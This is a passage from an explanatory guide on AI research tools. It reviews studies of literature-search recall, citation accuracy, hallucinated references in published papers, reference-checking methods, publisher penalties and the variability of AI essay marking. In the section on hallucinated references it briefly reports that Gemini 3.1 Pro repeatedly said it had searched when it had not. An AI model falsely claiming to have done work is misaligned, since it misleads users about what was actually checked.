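Running the search again should help when the results vary this much. If Opus 4.8's runs were independent, two runs together would find about 15 of the 19 papers, and three would find about 17. The real gain is probably smaller, because some papers are hard to find in any run.

This was one narrow subject, with papers going back to the 1980s and terminology that has since changed. Access may also have been a problem, since 37% of the real papers the agents cited were behind paywalls. But Romanov and colleagues mention earlier research in which AI searches missed 68 to 96% of relevant studies, so poor coverage is not limited to heart proteins.

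A more basic objection is that human reference lists are a doubtful standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) used a model to rate the references of 250 computer science papers for relevance. The model rated 51% of the human authors' choices as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88% of the works picked by the best automatic rankings. The human authors were also 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a co-author. However, the model rated each cited work only from its title and abstract, which the automatic rankings also used, so their high scores are not surprising. People also cite works for a method or a piece of software, and an abstract may not show that connection. The 19 heart studies are a firmer standard than most reference lists because each supplied measurements for the table.

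Sahu and colleagues also tried to find more of the works that authors had cited. Their system searched by keyword and then followed the reference lists of the papers it found, which raised the share of cited works found from under 20% to over 80%. The higher figure counts cited works anywhere in the first 10,000 results, but the best version had only 22% of them in its top 100. The system also started from the full text of a finished paper, which a writer at the beginning of a project does not have.

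Following citations gave more practical results in medicine. *BibliZap* describes a program that follows citations automatically and tests it on 66 published reviews. The reviewers' original searches of PubMed, the main medical database, found an average of 75% of the studies included in the reviews. Adding the program's 500 top-ranked results raised this to 91% and increased the median number of articles to look through from 1,889 to 2,388.

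### From sources to cited sentences

Current models are fairly good at reading a paper once they have it. In another part of their experiment, Romanov and colleagues uploaded 18 of the 19 papers and gave the models instructions written by an expert. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 correctly extracted 91% to 96% of the required details. When research agents had to find the papers as well, the best managed 40%.

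The models made more mistakes about context than about numbers. Across all seven models, at least 99% of the binding figures were right, but the models correctly identified which form of the protein had been measured in only 81% of cases. A chatbot reading Osei and Harland's invented sleep study might copy "25 minutes" correctly but apply it to weekends, although the study measured school nights.

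The next step, combining notes from several sources, is much less reliable. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems that divide the work among several agents. Searchers extract or summarise what they find, researchers turn it into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The team compared sentences with the material available to the agent and sorted faults into four types. The first is hallucination, where the material doesn't support the sentence. In the second, the material supports the sentence but came without a source. In the third, the agent had a source but left out the citation. In the fourth, the sentence cites only some of its sources, such as one of two studies.

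The researchers ran the systems on 20 questions and checked up to 10 sentences per agent for each. In Nvidia's system, AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts from single documents were faulty, compared with 62% of sentences summarising several search results and 71% of sentences in the researcher agents' notes. Weaker models did some of this work, but model strength cannot fully explain the difference. In a second system, MS-Agent, the weakest model summarised single documents and only 0.9% of its sentences were faulty, while a stronger model wrote the chapters and 62% of its sentences were faulty.

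In AI-Q's final reports, 59% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. The figure was 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model throughout and often attached invented statistics to real sources. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of AI-Q's faults to the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's faults were hallucinations and the rest were citation problems. The tracing works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first fault it finds, so it may attribute to the orchestrator an error that was already in the notes. The labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

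Two simple changes to AI-Q each raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to about 70% on a larger set of 50 questions, although the margins of error are nearly as large as the improvement. One change gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation.

Commercial chatbots have similar problems. Amani and colleagues broke replies into individual claims and looked for support in the pages the chatbot had retrieved. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the chatbot and setting. Other claims had support from a citation elsewhere in the reply. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% came from pages the chatbot had retrieved but never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page, and these were the least accurate. For ChatGPT,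 they scored 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation. When a linked page does not contain a claim, the claim may still be true and have come from another page, but the writer cannot tell from the reply.

### Real papers with wrong details

Even after finding the right paper, a model may cite it incorrectly. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search, giving them the title and first author of each paper and asking for an entry in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

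Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details and invented 1.8%. Issue numbers and DOIs were the least accurate, at 72% and 75.5%. The first author's surname was right about 91% of the time, but the full set of surnames was right 80% of the time. For recent papers, 65% of all details were correct.

Rao and Callison-Burch then had a program look up each paper's official record and told the model to correct its entry from that. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%, and the model introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right. When the models had to search, look up the record and write the entry in one step, they introduced errors into 4.8%. A writer can avoid most of these errors by exporting the entry from the publisher's page or a reference manager such as Zotero.

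Errors of this kind are also common in complete reviews. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study in which three models with search wrote 270 cardiology reviews containing 8,050 references. GPT-5.5 had problems in 11.5% of its references, Claude Opus 4.8 in 29.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 29.6%. Only 0.6% of the problem references were fabrications, or between 5 and 15 in total. In 77% of the problem references, the PubMed number belonged to a different article. Yesil Science describes this as citing real papers for claims they do not contain, but a wrong number corrupts the reference without showing whether the article it names supports the sentence.

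Some chatbots still hallucinate references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of the chatbot on orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of its 2,736 references were fabricated. In the test with 19 known papers, five of the seven agents invented no references, but 27 of the 60 different works cited by Qwen3.7-Plus and 20 of the 69 cited by GLM-5.2 did not exist. A chatbot may also say that it has searched when it hasn't. Romanov and colleagues saw this repeatedly with Gemini 3.1 Pro when they asked it to research how to write its own instructions.

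### Tools built for literature searches

*Eliot* (2026) describes several products that search scholarly databases rather than the open web. Consensus combines keyword search with search by meaning, Elicit helps with the stages of a formal review, and Undermind follows citations and estimates how complete its search is.

The most favourable results come from OpenScholar, a free system that draws on its own store of papers. According to *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models*, its citations were as accurate as those of human experts. Other experts preferred its answers to human-written ones 51% of the time when it ran on a small model and 70% when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time. These were answers to scientific questions, which are easier to get right than a full review. In *Performance of 5 Large Language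 Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a test on children's surgery, all 47 references from the medical tool OpenEvidence were verifiable, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39. General chatbots can do well too. Five of the nine models in *Trust, truth and transparency*, including ChatGPT-5 Think, invented no references on surgical questions.

The specialised tools still miss relevant works. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* compared PubMed, ChatGPT-5, Consensus, Elicit and Scite on four cardiology topics. Together, the five missed 26 of the 59 studies in earlier human reviews, though each search returned only about ten articles. But in all four cases examined by *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Elicit found relevant studies that the human reviewers had missed.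 Both results support using such a tool alongside an ordinary database search.

### Asking for a strategy, a list or finished prose

The writer of the school essay could ask the chatbot only for a search strategy, meaning a set of terms and databases to try. It might suggest "bell times" and "delayed start" as well as "later school start", and "attainment" as well as "exam marks". The writer then runs the searches, sees all the results and can record what they did. That record matters in a formal review, and none of the five tools in *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) could export a report with details such as the search date and database. This option takes the most time because the writer has to sort through the results.

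A list of candidate papers is quicker, and most of its faults are easy to correct. The writer reads each paper before citing it, so the chatbot's summary never gets into the essay unchecked. The main risk is that the list omits relevant works. Repeating the request, trying a second chatbot and following the reference lists of the best papers should all reduce that risk. For an ordinary essay, finding candidate papers is probably the best use of a search tool.

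Finished prose saves the most time at first, but it can contain every error described above, and the writer has to correct them afterwards. Its confident account of the field also hides the choice of sources. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) points out that judging such a review requires the knowledge of the field that the review was supposed to provide. Finished prose suits someone who already knows the subject, or who wants a first overview and does not intend to submit it.

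*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared AI tools with a human review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a flow of warm air that brings thunderstorms to western Europe. Three of the tools also wrote syntheses. Two proposed research gaps close to those in the human review, while the third repeated gaps the articles had already pointed out. The paper concludes that the tools can help with parts of a review but cannot yet write one alone. It also warns that doctoral students who know the literature only through AI-written syntheses will be unable to place their own research within it.

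## Checking a reference list, and what happens when no one does

A reference needs the same checks whether a chatbot recalled it, found it with a search tool or added it while polishing a paragraph. Five checks cover all three kinds of bad reference. Doing them in order saves time, because the first takes a few seconds and the last means reading part of the work.

### Five checks

The first check on a reference is to enter its DOI on the DOI Foundation's public website, which opens the page of the work the DOI belongs to. If a different article appears, or nothing does, the reference has a fault, but the work may still exist. Kemal İlter rechecked the references of 50 survey papers for *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* and found two real works whose publisher displays DOIs that nobody registered, so entering them opens no page.

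The second check is to search for the exact title in quotation marks. Most hallucinated references fail it. A result counts only if it is a page for the work itself, because fake references have started to appear in the databases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a Google Scholar entry for a paper on tricking chatbots, supposedly from the proceedings of a 2024 conference. The proceedings contain no such paper, but at least two real papers cite it.

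If the search finds nothing, the journal's table of contents for that year usually shows whether the paper exists. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, followed this order when they checked suspicious references by hand for *Nature*. They called a reference invalid only if it was also missing from the journal's archive, and they put references whose archives they could not consult in a separate category.

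The third check is to compare the authors, year and journal with those on the publisher's page. It catches corrupted references and some that İlter calls chimeric, which combine details of real works into a publication that does not exist. One chimeric reference cited Self-Refine, a well-known 2023 paper on having models improve their own answers. The identifier was correct, but the authors were invented and "with GPT-4" was added to the end of the title. A writer who only followed the link would have found a real paper with nearly the same title. İlter counts this reference as fabricated, though a more lenient reader could call it a badly corrupted reference to a real paper.

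The fourth check is to open the work. This confirms that the database entry refers to a real work, and it shows whether the "study" is really a conference abstract or whether the journal has retracted it. The fifth check is to find the passage that supports the claim, which a catalogue search cannot do.

The three invented references from the school essay fail at different points:

| Check | Harland and Whitcombe (2019), which does not exist | Osei and Harland (2015), with the wrong year and journal | Osei and Harland (2017), cited for exam marks |
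|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve the identifier | Leads nowhere | Leads to the 2017 article, if the DOI is right | Leads to the article |
| Search the exact title | **No match** | Finds the 2017 article | Finds the article |
| Compare authors, year and journal | Nothing to compare | **Year and journal differ** | All agree |
| Open the work | Nothing to open | Opens | Opens |
| Find the supporting passage | Nothing to read | Depends on the claim | **Nothing about marks** |

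### How far to trust a flag

Checking 60 references by hand is tedious, but free programs such as CheckIfExist can do much of the first three checks. They look up each reference in open catalogues such as Crossref and OpenAlex and flag any that don't match. The share of flags that are correct depends on both the program and the list.

Suppose a checker flags 90% of hallucinated references and 5% of real ones. A chatbot supplied the school essay's 60 references from memory, and six of them, or 10%, do not exist. On average, the checker will flag 5.4 of the six and 2.7 of the 54 real ones, so about two thirds of its flags will be correct.

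Now suppose the writer collected the references from a library database and only 1% are hallucinated, which is an average of 0.6 per list. The checker flags 0.54 of these and 2.97 of the real ones, and only about 15% of its flags are right. The checker works just as well as before and raises about as many false alarms, but it has far fewer fakes to find. If h is the share of hallucinated references in the list, then

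share of flags that are right = 0.9h / (0.9h + 0.05(1 − h))

In the list with six fakes, the checker has a one-in-ten chance of missing each fake. If the misses are independent, there is a 47% chance that it misses at least one, so a list from a chatbot's memory may still contain a fake after it has been checked. In a carefully collected list, by contrast, a flag is probably a false alarm.

In a small test, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, used a checker on 100 references from reports by Consensus and Undermind, two literature search tools. None of the references were fake, but the checker flagged seven as suspicious because of missing DOIs, different versions of the same title, a wrong first author and, in one case, a word missing from the title.

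Sakai and colleagues examined a much larger set: 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops. A program flagged references whose titles had no close match in four databases, and the researchers then checked the flagged references by hand until they found a hallucinated one or had checked them all.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a hallucinated reference | Share |
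|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 | 86% |

When a paper had only one flag, it was nearly always a false alarm. If every flag had the same 5% chance of being right, only about 20% of papers with four flags would contain a hallucinated reference. In fact, 61% did, so hallucinated references tend to occur together. A writer who confirms one fake in a list should check all the other references by hand, including those that the program passed.

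### Audits that accused real works

The writer of an essay loses a few minutes to a false alarm, but in an audit of thousands of references, false alarms can become the main result. In the first version of a paper, from January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models were untraceable, and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. After a reader asked how the figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter went back to the data and withdrew the result in November 2026. The new audit found that 13 of the 9,012 references it could check, or 0.14%, were fabricated.

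The first audit's program read the reference lists from PDF files. Converting a PDF to plain text often loses spaces, so the program joined many DOIs to the next word and reported that the resulting identifiers did not resolve. It also seems to have read pieces of tables and captions as references. None of the 939 citations it classed as untraceable was fabricated. When İlter read the lists from the authors' original files, 652 of the 939 matched the cited work automatically, and 208 corresponded to no reference. The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, three of which contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

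The improved program was still a poor detector by itself. Only five of the 49 references it marked as possible fabrications were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Comparing authors automatically caught only two of the nine chimeric references, since many of the altered titles no longer led to the real paper. İlter found most of the fabrications by reading the entries, with Claude helping to prepare the verdicts. No second person checked those verdicts independently. Even if all four unresolved cases were fabricated, the rate would rise only to 0.19%.

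Checkers also make mistakes when a real work is missing from the database they use. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, took excerpts from American court briefs, planted errors in half of them and had AI models look for the errors. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, apparently treating absence from the database as proof that they were fake. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the others by looking elsewhere.

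With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, compared with 58.2% without them, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8, working through the programming tool Claude Code, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in the collection had an error, far more than in an ordinary brief, so these flags would be right less often in normal use.

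Newer models will probably do better, but they still can't check a case in a database they can't open. GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because many cases' official page numbers are available only in paid databases. References to local journals, older books or work in other languages are similarly hard to check. In the *Nature* investigation, Naddaf and Quill checked the 100 publications that a commercial tool had ranked as most suspicious. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65 and found the suspicious references in 22 to be genuine. They could not decide about the other 13, which included papers citing regional journals in languages other than English.

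### How many reach print

Even with these cautions, there is good evidence that hallucinated references in published work have increased. Sakai and colleagues confirmed that 20 of the conference papers from 2024 and 275 of those from 2025 contained at least one, a rise from about 0.3% of papers to 2.6%. EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, accounted for 154 of the 275. These are minimum figures, because the program checked only references that mentioned the ACL conferences or arXiv, the main server for preprints (papers posted before peer review) in physics, mathematics and computer science.

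*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences), and from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles. A program searched for each title in two large catalogues, removed references to non-academic sources, corrected badly extracted titles and searched again. It then looked up the references that still had no match in Google Scholar. Those it couldn't find there either formed the "unmatched" group.

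Some unmatched references are real works with misspelled titles or obscure publishers. To estimate how many of the others are hallucinated, Zhao and colleagues took the share of unmatched references before chatbots became common, which stayed fairly steady until late 2022, and subtracted it from the later share. If a server had 1.0% unmatched references before ChatGPT and 1.4% now, they would estimate that 0.4% of its references, or 4,000 in every million, are hallucinated. The method cannot identify which ones, but it avoids the error in İlter's first audit because the program's false alarms occur in both periods and cancel out.

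By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The researchers projected a total of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025. That number is less precise than it looks, because their data stopped in August and they assumed that the trends continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they had sampled one paper in ten and must have scaled up the result.

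The subtraction also assumes that ordinary errors stayed constant. If authors began to cite more blog posts and software documentation, which the catalogues don't list, the unmatched share would rise without any hallucination. Such items made up 79 of the 326 doubtful references that İlter judged by hand. Zhao and colleagues filtered out most non-academic sources and found more unmatched references in papers whose wording showed signs of AI use. But AI researchers may both use chatbots more and cite more blog posts, so the increase in biology and medicine is better evidence of hallucination.

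Most of the affected papers otherwise looked normal. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half of the references were unmatched grew by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth were unmatched grew by 3.6 points. Authors accepting some of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them could produce this pattern, but a few wholly fake papers could not.

Existing safeguards stopped few of these references. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists. The papers they rejected had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those they accepted, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references still got through. The researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. That figure may be somewhat too high if it includes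 real works that the search missed, since an editor would have no reason to remove those.

### The medical audit

Topaz and colleagues, who ran the test of 26 models, also audited the published literature and published their results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. A program compared 97.1 million references with identifiers, from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, against the official records for those identifiers. It filtered the mismatches to remove false alarms, then searched for the remaining titles in four databases, including Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them.

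The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and for early 2026 (up to the seventh week) one in 277. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two, but in a 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the program checked were fake. All 18 fitted the article's narrow subject and named real urologists. According to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time.

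About 91% of the program's verdicts were right, so a few hundred of the 4,046 references may be real. The program probably missed a much larger number of fabricated ones. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues counted 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Zhao's rate for PubMed Central in August of that year works out at roughly 1,400 per 10,000, more than 25 times as many. A likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit, as Practical Neurology notes, left out references without PubMed identifiers. A nonexistent article has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include it only if the reference carried another article's identifier.

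The *Nature* investigation falls between the two. Naddaf and Quill confirmed invalid references in 65 of some 4,000 publications from 2025, or about 1.6%, compared with 0.2% of papers in the *Lancet* audit for that year. They estimate that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain invalid references, if the same rate holds for the roughly 7 million published worldwide. They checked only the 100 most suspicious publications by hand, so the true rate in their sample is probably higher.

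Chatbots may not be the only cause of the increase. Topaz and colleagues also mention more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the databases index. They found signs of paper mills. Eleven papers published in one surgical journal in 2025 had the same two core co-authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the timing points to chatbots, because papers written with them would reach the archive from mid-2024, when the steepest rise began. This argument is weaker than it looks, because they put the delay between submission and publication at only 100 to 200 days. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so that delay alone would have put the rise in 2023. To explain a rise in mid-2024, authors must also have taken a year or so to start relying on chatbots for references. Zhao and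 colleagues suggest that the rise came when chatbots began to offer search and research modes. These modes fabricate far fewer references than a model working from memory, so this explanation works only if many more people began asking chatbots for references.

Zhao's results answer both objections better. PubMed indexing can't explain an increase on arXiv or SSRN, and paper mills can't easily explain why fake references are spread thinly over so many otherwise ordinary papers. Mills may also use chatbots, in which case the two explanations overlap.

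None of this shows where a particular fake reference came from. An author may have copied it from another paper or from a contaminated database without using a chatbot. Checking would have caught it in either case, but Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copied bibliography entries into their papers without looking at them.

### Rules and penalties

arXiv can suspend authors for a year. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty on X in May 2026. As 404 Media reported, it applies where there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output, and hallucinated references count as such evidence. A section chair has to confirm the decision and the authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

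According to Dietterich, suspended authors could afterwards post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can apply for reinstatement after the year's suspension, and the requirement for peer-reviewed work applies in "a number of cases" and usually ends after three papers. All co-authors who agreed to be named on a paper normally share the responsibility. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

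ACL (2026) has taken the strictest action of any conference so far. In its final checks before publication, it found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works, and it rejected them all. Software had flagged the references and senior reviewers had confirmed each case. The authors have to go through the normal resubmission process. The organisers of ICLR, another large AI conference, told Naddaf and Quill that they had rejected every 2026 submission found to contain hallucinated references, but did not say how many there were. Screening had flagged references in around 1,000 manuscripts.

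The current handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, states that hallucinated citations violate its code of conduct but sets no specific penalty for them. For breaches of its separate code of ethics, it lists removal from the reviewing system, loss of publication status, reports to the authors' institutions and to other conferences, and sanctions at future meetings. In 2025, NeurIPS had already reserved the right to revoke the publication of papers that violated the code of conduct, for example by including AI-generated references. That year's conference still accepted at least 53 papers with a hallucinated reference, according to an independent analysis cited in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a blog post about whether such papers should be retracted or only corrected.

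Sakai and colleagues would give authors a checking tool before submission and let them publish corrections afterwards. They argue that a fake reference may have come from a database, and that reviewers accepted the affected papers for their results, not their bibliographies. ACL's organisers reply that authors have a duty to confirm that every cited work exists, wherever the reference came from.

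Journals decide case by case how to handle fake references. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited an article under his name that he did not recognise. The reference was a garbled version of one of his preprints, suggested by ChatGPT. One of the paper's authors said that they had checked the references ChatGPT helped to find, and that this one had got in by accident during drafting. The journal corrected the paper. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and does not let the authors resubmit.

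Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, two ethicists quoted in the *Nature* feature, would treat literature reviews more severely than other papers. They argue that if a review's conclusions rest on works that do not exist, its author has in effect made up data, which is research misconduct.

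## Why the same draft gets different criticism

A writer can't check criticism against a catalogue as they can a reference. If a chatbot praises the structure of the school essay on Monday and complains about it on Thursday, the writer has to work out why before moving any paragraphs. The difference may come from chance in how the chatbot chooses tokens. The writer may also have worded the request differently, revealed their own opinion of the essay, used another chatbot, or returned to the same chatbot after the company had replaced its model. Sending the same request again shows how much of the difference is due to chance, but it doesn't test the other causes.

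### Marks from repeated runs

Two small studies of repeated marking seem to contradict each other. Fitriani and Rini (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Assess Writing?*, had the free version of ChatGPT mark 23 descriptive texts by Indonesian students of English three times each, in separate sessions. Agreement between the three rounds was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models mark 67 essays by Italian psychology students three times each. Median agreement was below 0.30 on a different measure, Kendall's W, where 1 is also perfect.

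Much of the difference comes from the texts. The statistic that Fitriani and Rini used is roughly

agreement = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between runs)

Their marks ranged from 5 to 19, and their figures imply a variance of about 10.1 between texts and 0.7 between runs, which gives an agreement of 0.93. If the marks had varied just as much between runs, but the texts had been so alike that the variance between them was only 0.4, agreement would have dropped to 0.36. The Italian essays were alike in this way. Human markers gave them an average of 26 out of 30, and each model's marks had a standard deviation of only 0.57 to 0.80 points.

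Kendall's W compares only the order in which each run ranks the essays. Three random orders would give a W of about 0.33 on average, and ties push it lower. Three of the five models apparently gave every essay full marks for relevance in all three runs, so W was 0.00 even though the marks were perfectly repeatable (reliable, but not valid). The low figures therefore mean that the models could not put a set of similar, mostly good essays in a stable order, not that the marks varied widely. Each model's average hardly changed from run to run.

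A writer who compares two versions of one essay has the same problem, because the versions are so alike. If the mark rises from seven to eight out of ten after a revision, the increase may be due entirely to chance.

How much the criticism varies by chance also depends on the model. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review ten conference papers ten times each. Repeated ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to the ICLR conference, and reran four of them on about two dozen papers. The accept-or-reject verdict changed on one paper for each of two Claude Opus versions, on three papers for one Gemini model, and on five for another.

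Human reviewers often disagree. Across 36,464 submissions to the same conference, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of AI reviewers reached more consistent decisions than human committees when the same model ran twice. Agreement between models from different companies was more mixed, and in some cases worse than chance.

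### Comments from repeated runs

Comments vary more than marks. In the Indonesian study, ChatGPT commented on one text about a beach under the same five headings in every round, but its advice changed. On organisation, it recommended linking words such as "Next" and "Also" in the first two rounds, and a stronger opening and a conclusion in the third. A student who sent the text once would have received only one of these recommendations.

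The calculation used earlier for cited studies also works for two lists of comments:

overlap = shared points / (points in list A + points in list B − shared points)

If one reply lists eight faults in the school essay and the next lists seven, five of which were also in the first, the two replies list ten different faults and share five of them, an overlap of 50%.

Two replies can have a low overlap even when all their comments are correct. If the essay has 20 real faults and each reply picks eight of them at random, two replies will share 3.2 faults on average and name 12.8 different faults between them, an overlap of about 25%. Contradictions between replies are more worrying than differences in which faults they mention.

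Measured agreement between reviews also depends on who decides whether two comments match. "The evidence is thin" and "add more studies" could be counted as one point or two. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured the overlap between conference reviews of the same paper and found 10.9% to 14.8%, depending on which model grouped the claims.

Stock comments raise the measured similarity between AI reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviews of the same paper were very similar, but so were AI reviews of different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that human reviews overlapped less with AI comments on a different paper from the same journal than with AI comments on the same paper,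 so at least some of the AI comments were specific to the paper. The two results are compatible, because the first study measured the similarity of whole texts, which stock phrases inflate, and the second counted matching points. A writer can check for stock comments by giving the chatbot an unrelated essay and ignoring any comment that it makes on both.

Chatbots probably repeat some kinds of comment more consistently than others. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put 44 questions about one paper to a DeepSeek model eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of the answers averaged 0.66. It was higher for questions about the paper's publication details (0.92) and its data and sources (0.75), but answers to open-ended questions varied more and lowered the average. None of the questions asked for criticism, but the pattern suggests that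 a chatbot will repeat a specific comment, such as "sleep debt is undefined", more reliably than a general one, such as "the argument lacks depth".

### The wording of the request

In an experiment on wording, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Each model marked every essay with 27 different requests, which combined three choices:

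- The request contained no marking criteria, a short description of each grade, or the full marking scheme.
- It gave no information about the usual spread of grades, or stated the spread, or stated it and warned that models tend to bunch their marks.
- It asked for a mark straight away, for a judgement of three separate aspects first, or for a grade band first and then a mark within it.

The researchers compared the results with human marks on a percentage scale. The table gives the typical error, in marks, of the best and worst combinations of model and request.

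| University | Best combination | Worst combination | Giving every essay the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

With a bad combination, the models did worse than someone who gave every essay the average mark. But the gap between the best and worst results overstates the effect of wording. Corsi and colleagues call it an upper bound because they picked the extremes after seeing the results. At each university, the best and worst results also came from different models, so the gap includes the effect of changing the model.

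No wording worked best everywhere. The full marking scheme was part of the best combination at two universities, but also of the worst at one of them. Gemini's accuracy depended most on the criteria, while GPT's and Claude's depended most on the method of reaching the mark, though these estimates are rough because they are based on 27 requests per model. The effect on any single essay was small. Wording accounted for 0.4% to 2.0% of the variation in marks, depending on the model, and a typical change might move an essay by two or three marks. That matters to a university marking a whole year group, but an individual writer mainly needs to keep the wording the same when comparing drafts.

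The wording of the request also affects the comments. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) tested feedback on short stories and found that adding two examples to the request, one of them a story labelled "perfect as-is", doubled the share of replies that gave a story that label. A writer who pastes in a sample of friendly feedback to show the format may therefore get friendlier feedback.

A chatbot adds its own instructions to every request, and the writer doesn't see them. When Guo replaced the instructions built into Claude Code with a single line, the share of papers that Claude Opus 4.6 rated favourably fell from 82% to 57%. The same change didn't alter any of Claude Opus 5.5's ratings. The same model can therefore rate a draft differently in two products, even if the writer types the same words.

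### An audit of twelve models

The most thorough study of differences between models, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), looked for the faults in models that researchers have long studied in people who mark essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

Twelve models from four companies marked 2,377 school essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, which is scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five criteria. The other 1,400 were English essays from a public collection. Each model marked every essay three times, except for one that became unavailable before the English part.

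The main finding was about severity, a marker's steady tendency to give lower or higher marks than others. The table covers the Portuguese essays.

| Model | Average difference from the human mark | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
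| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
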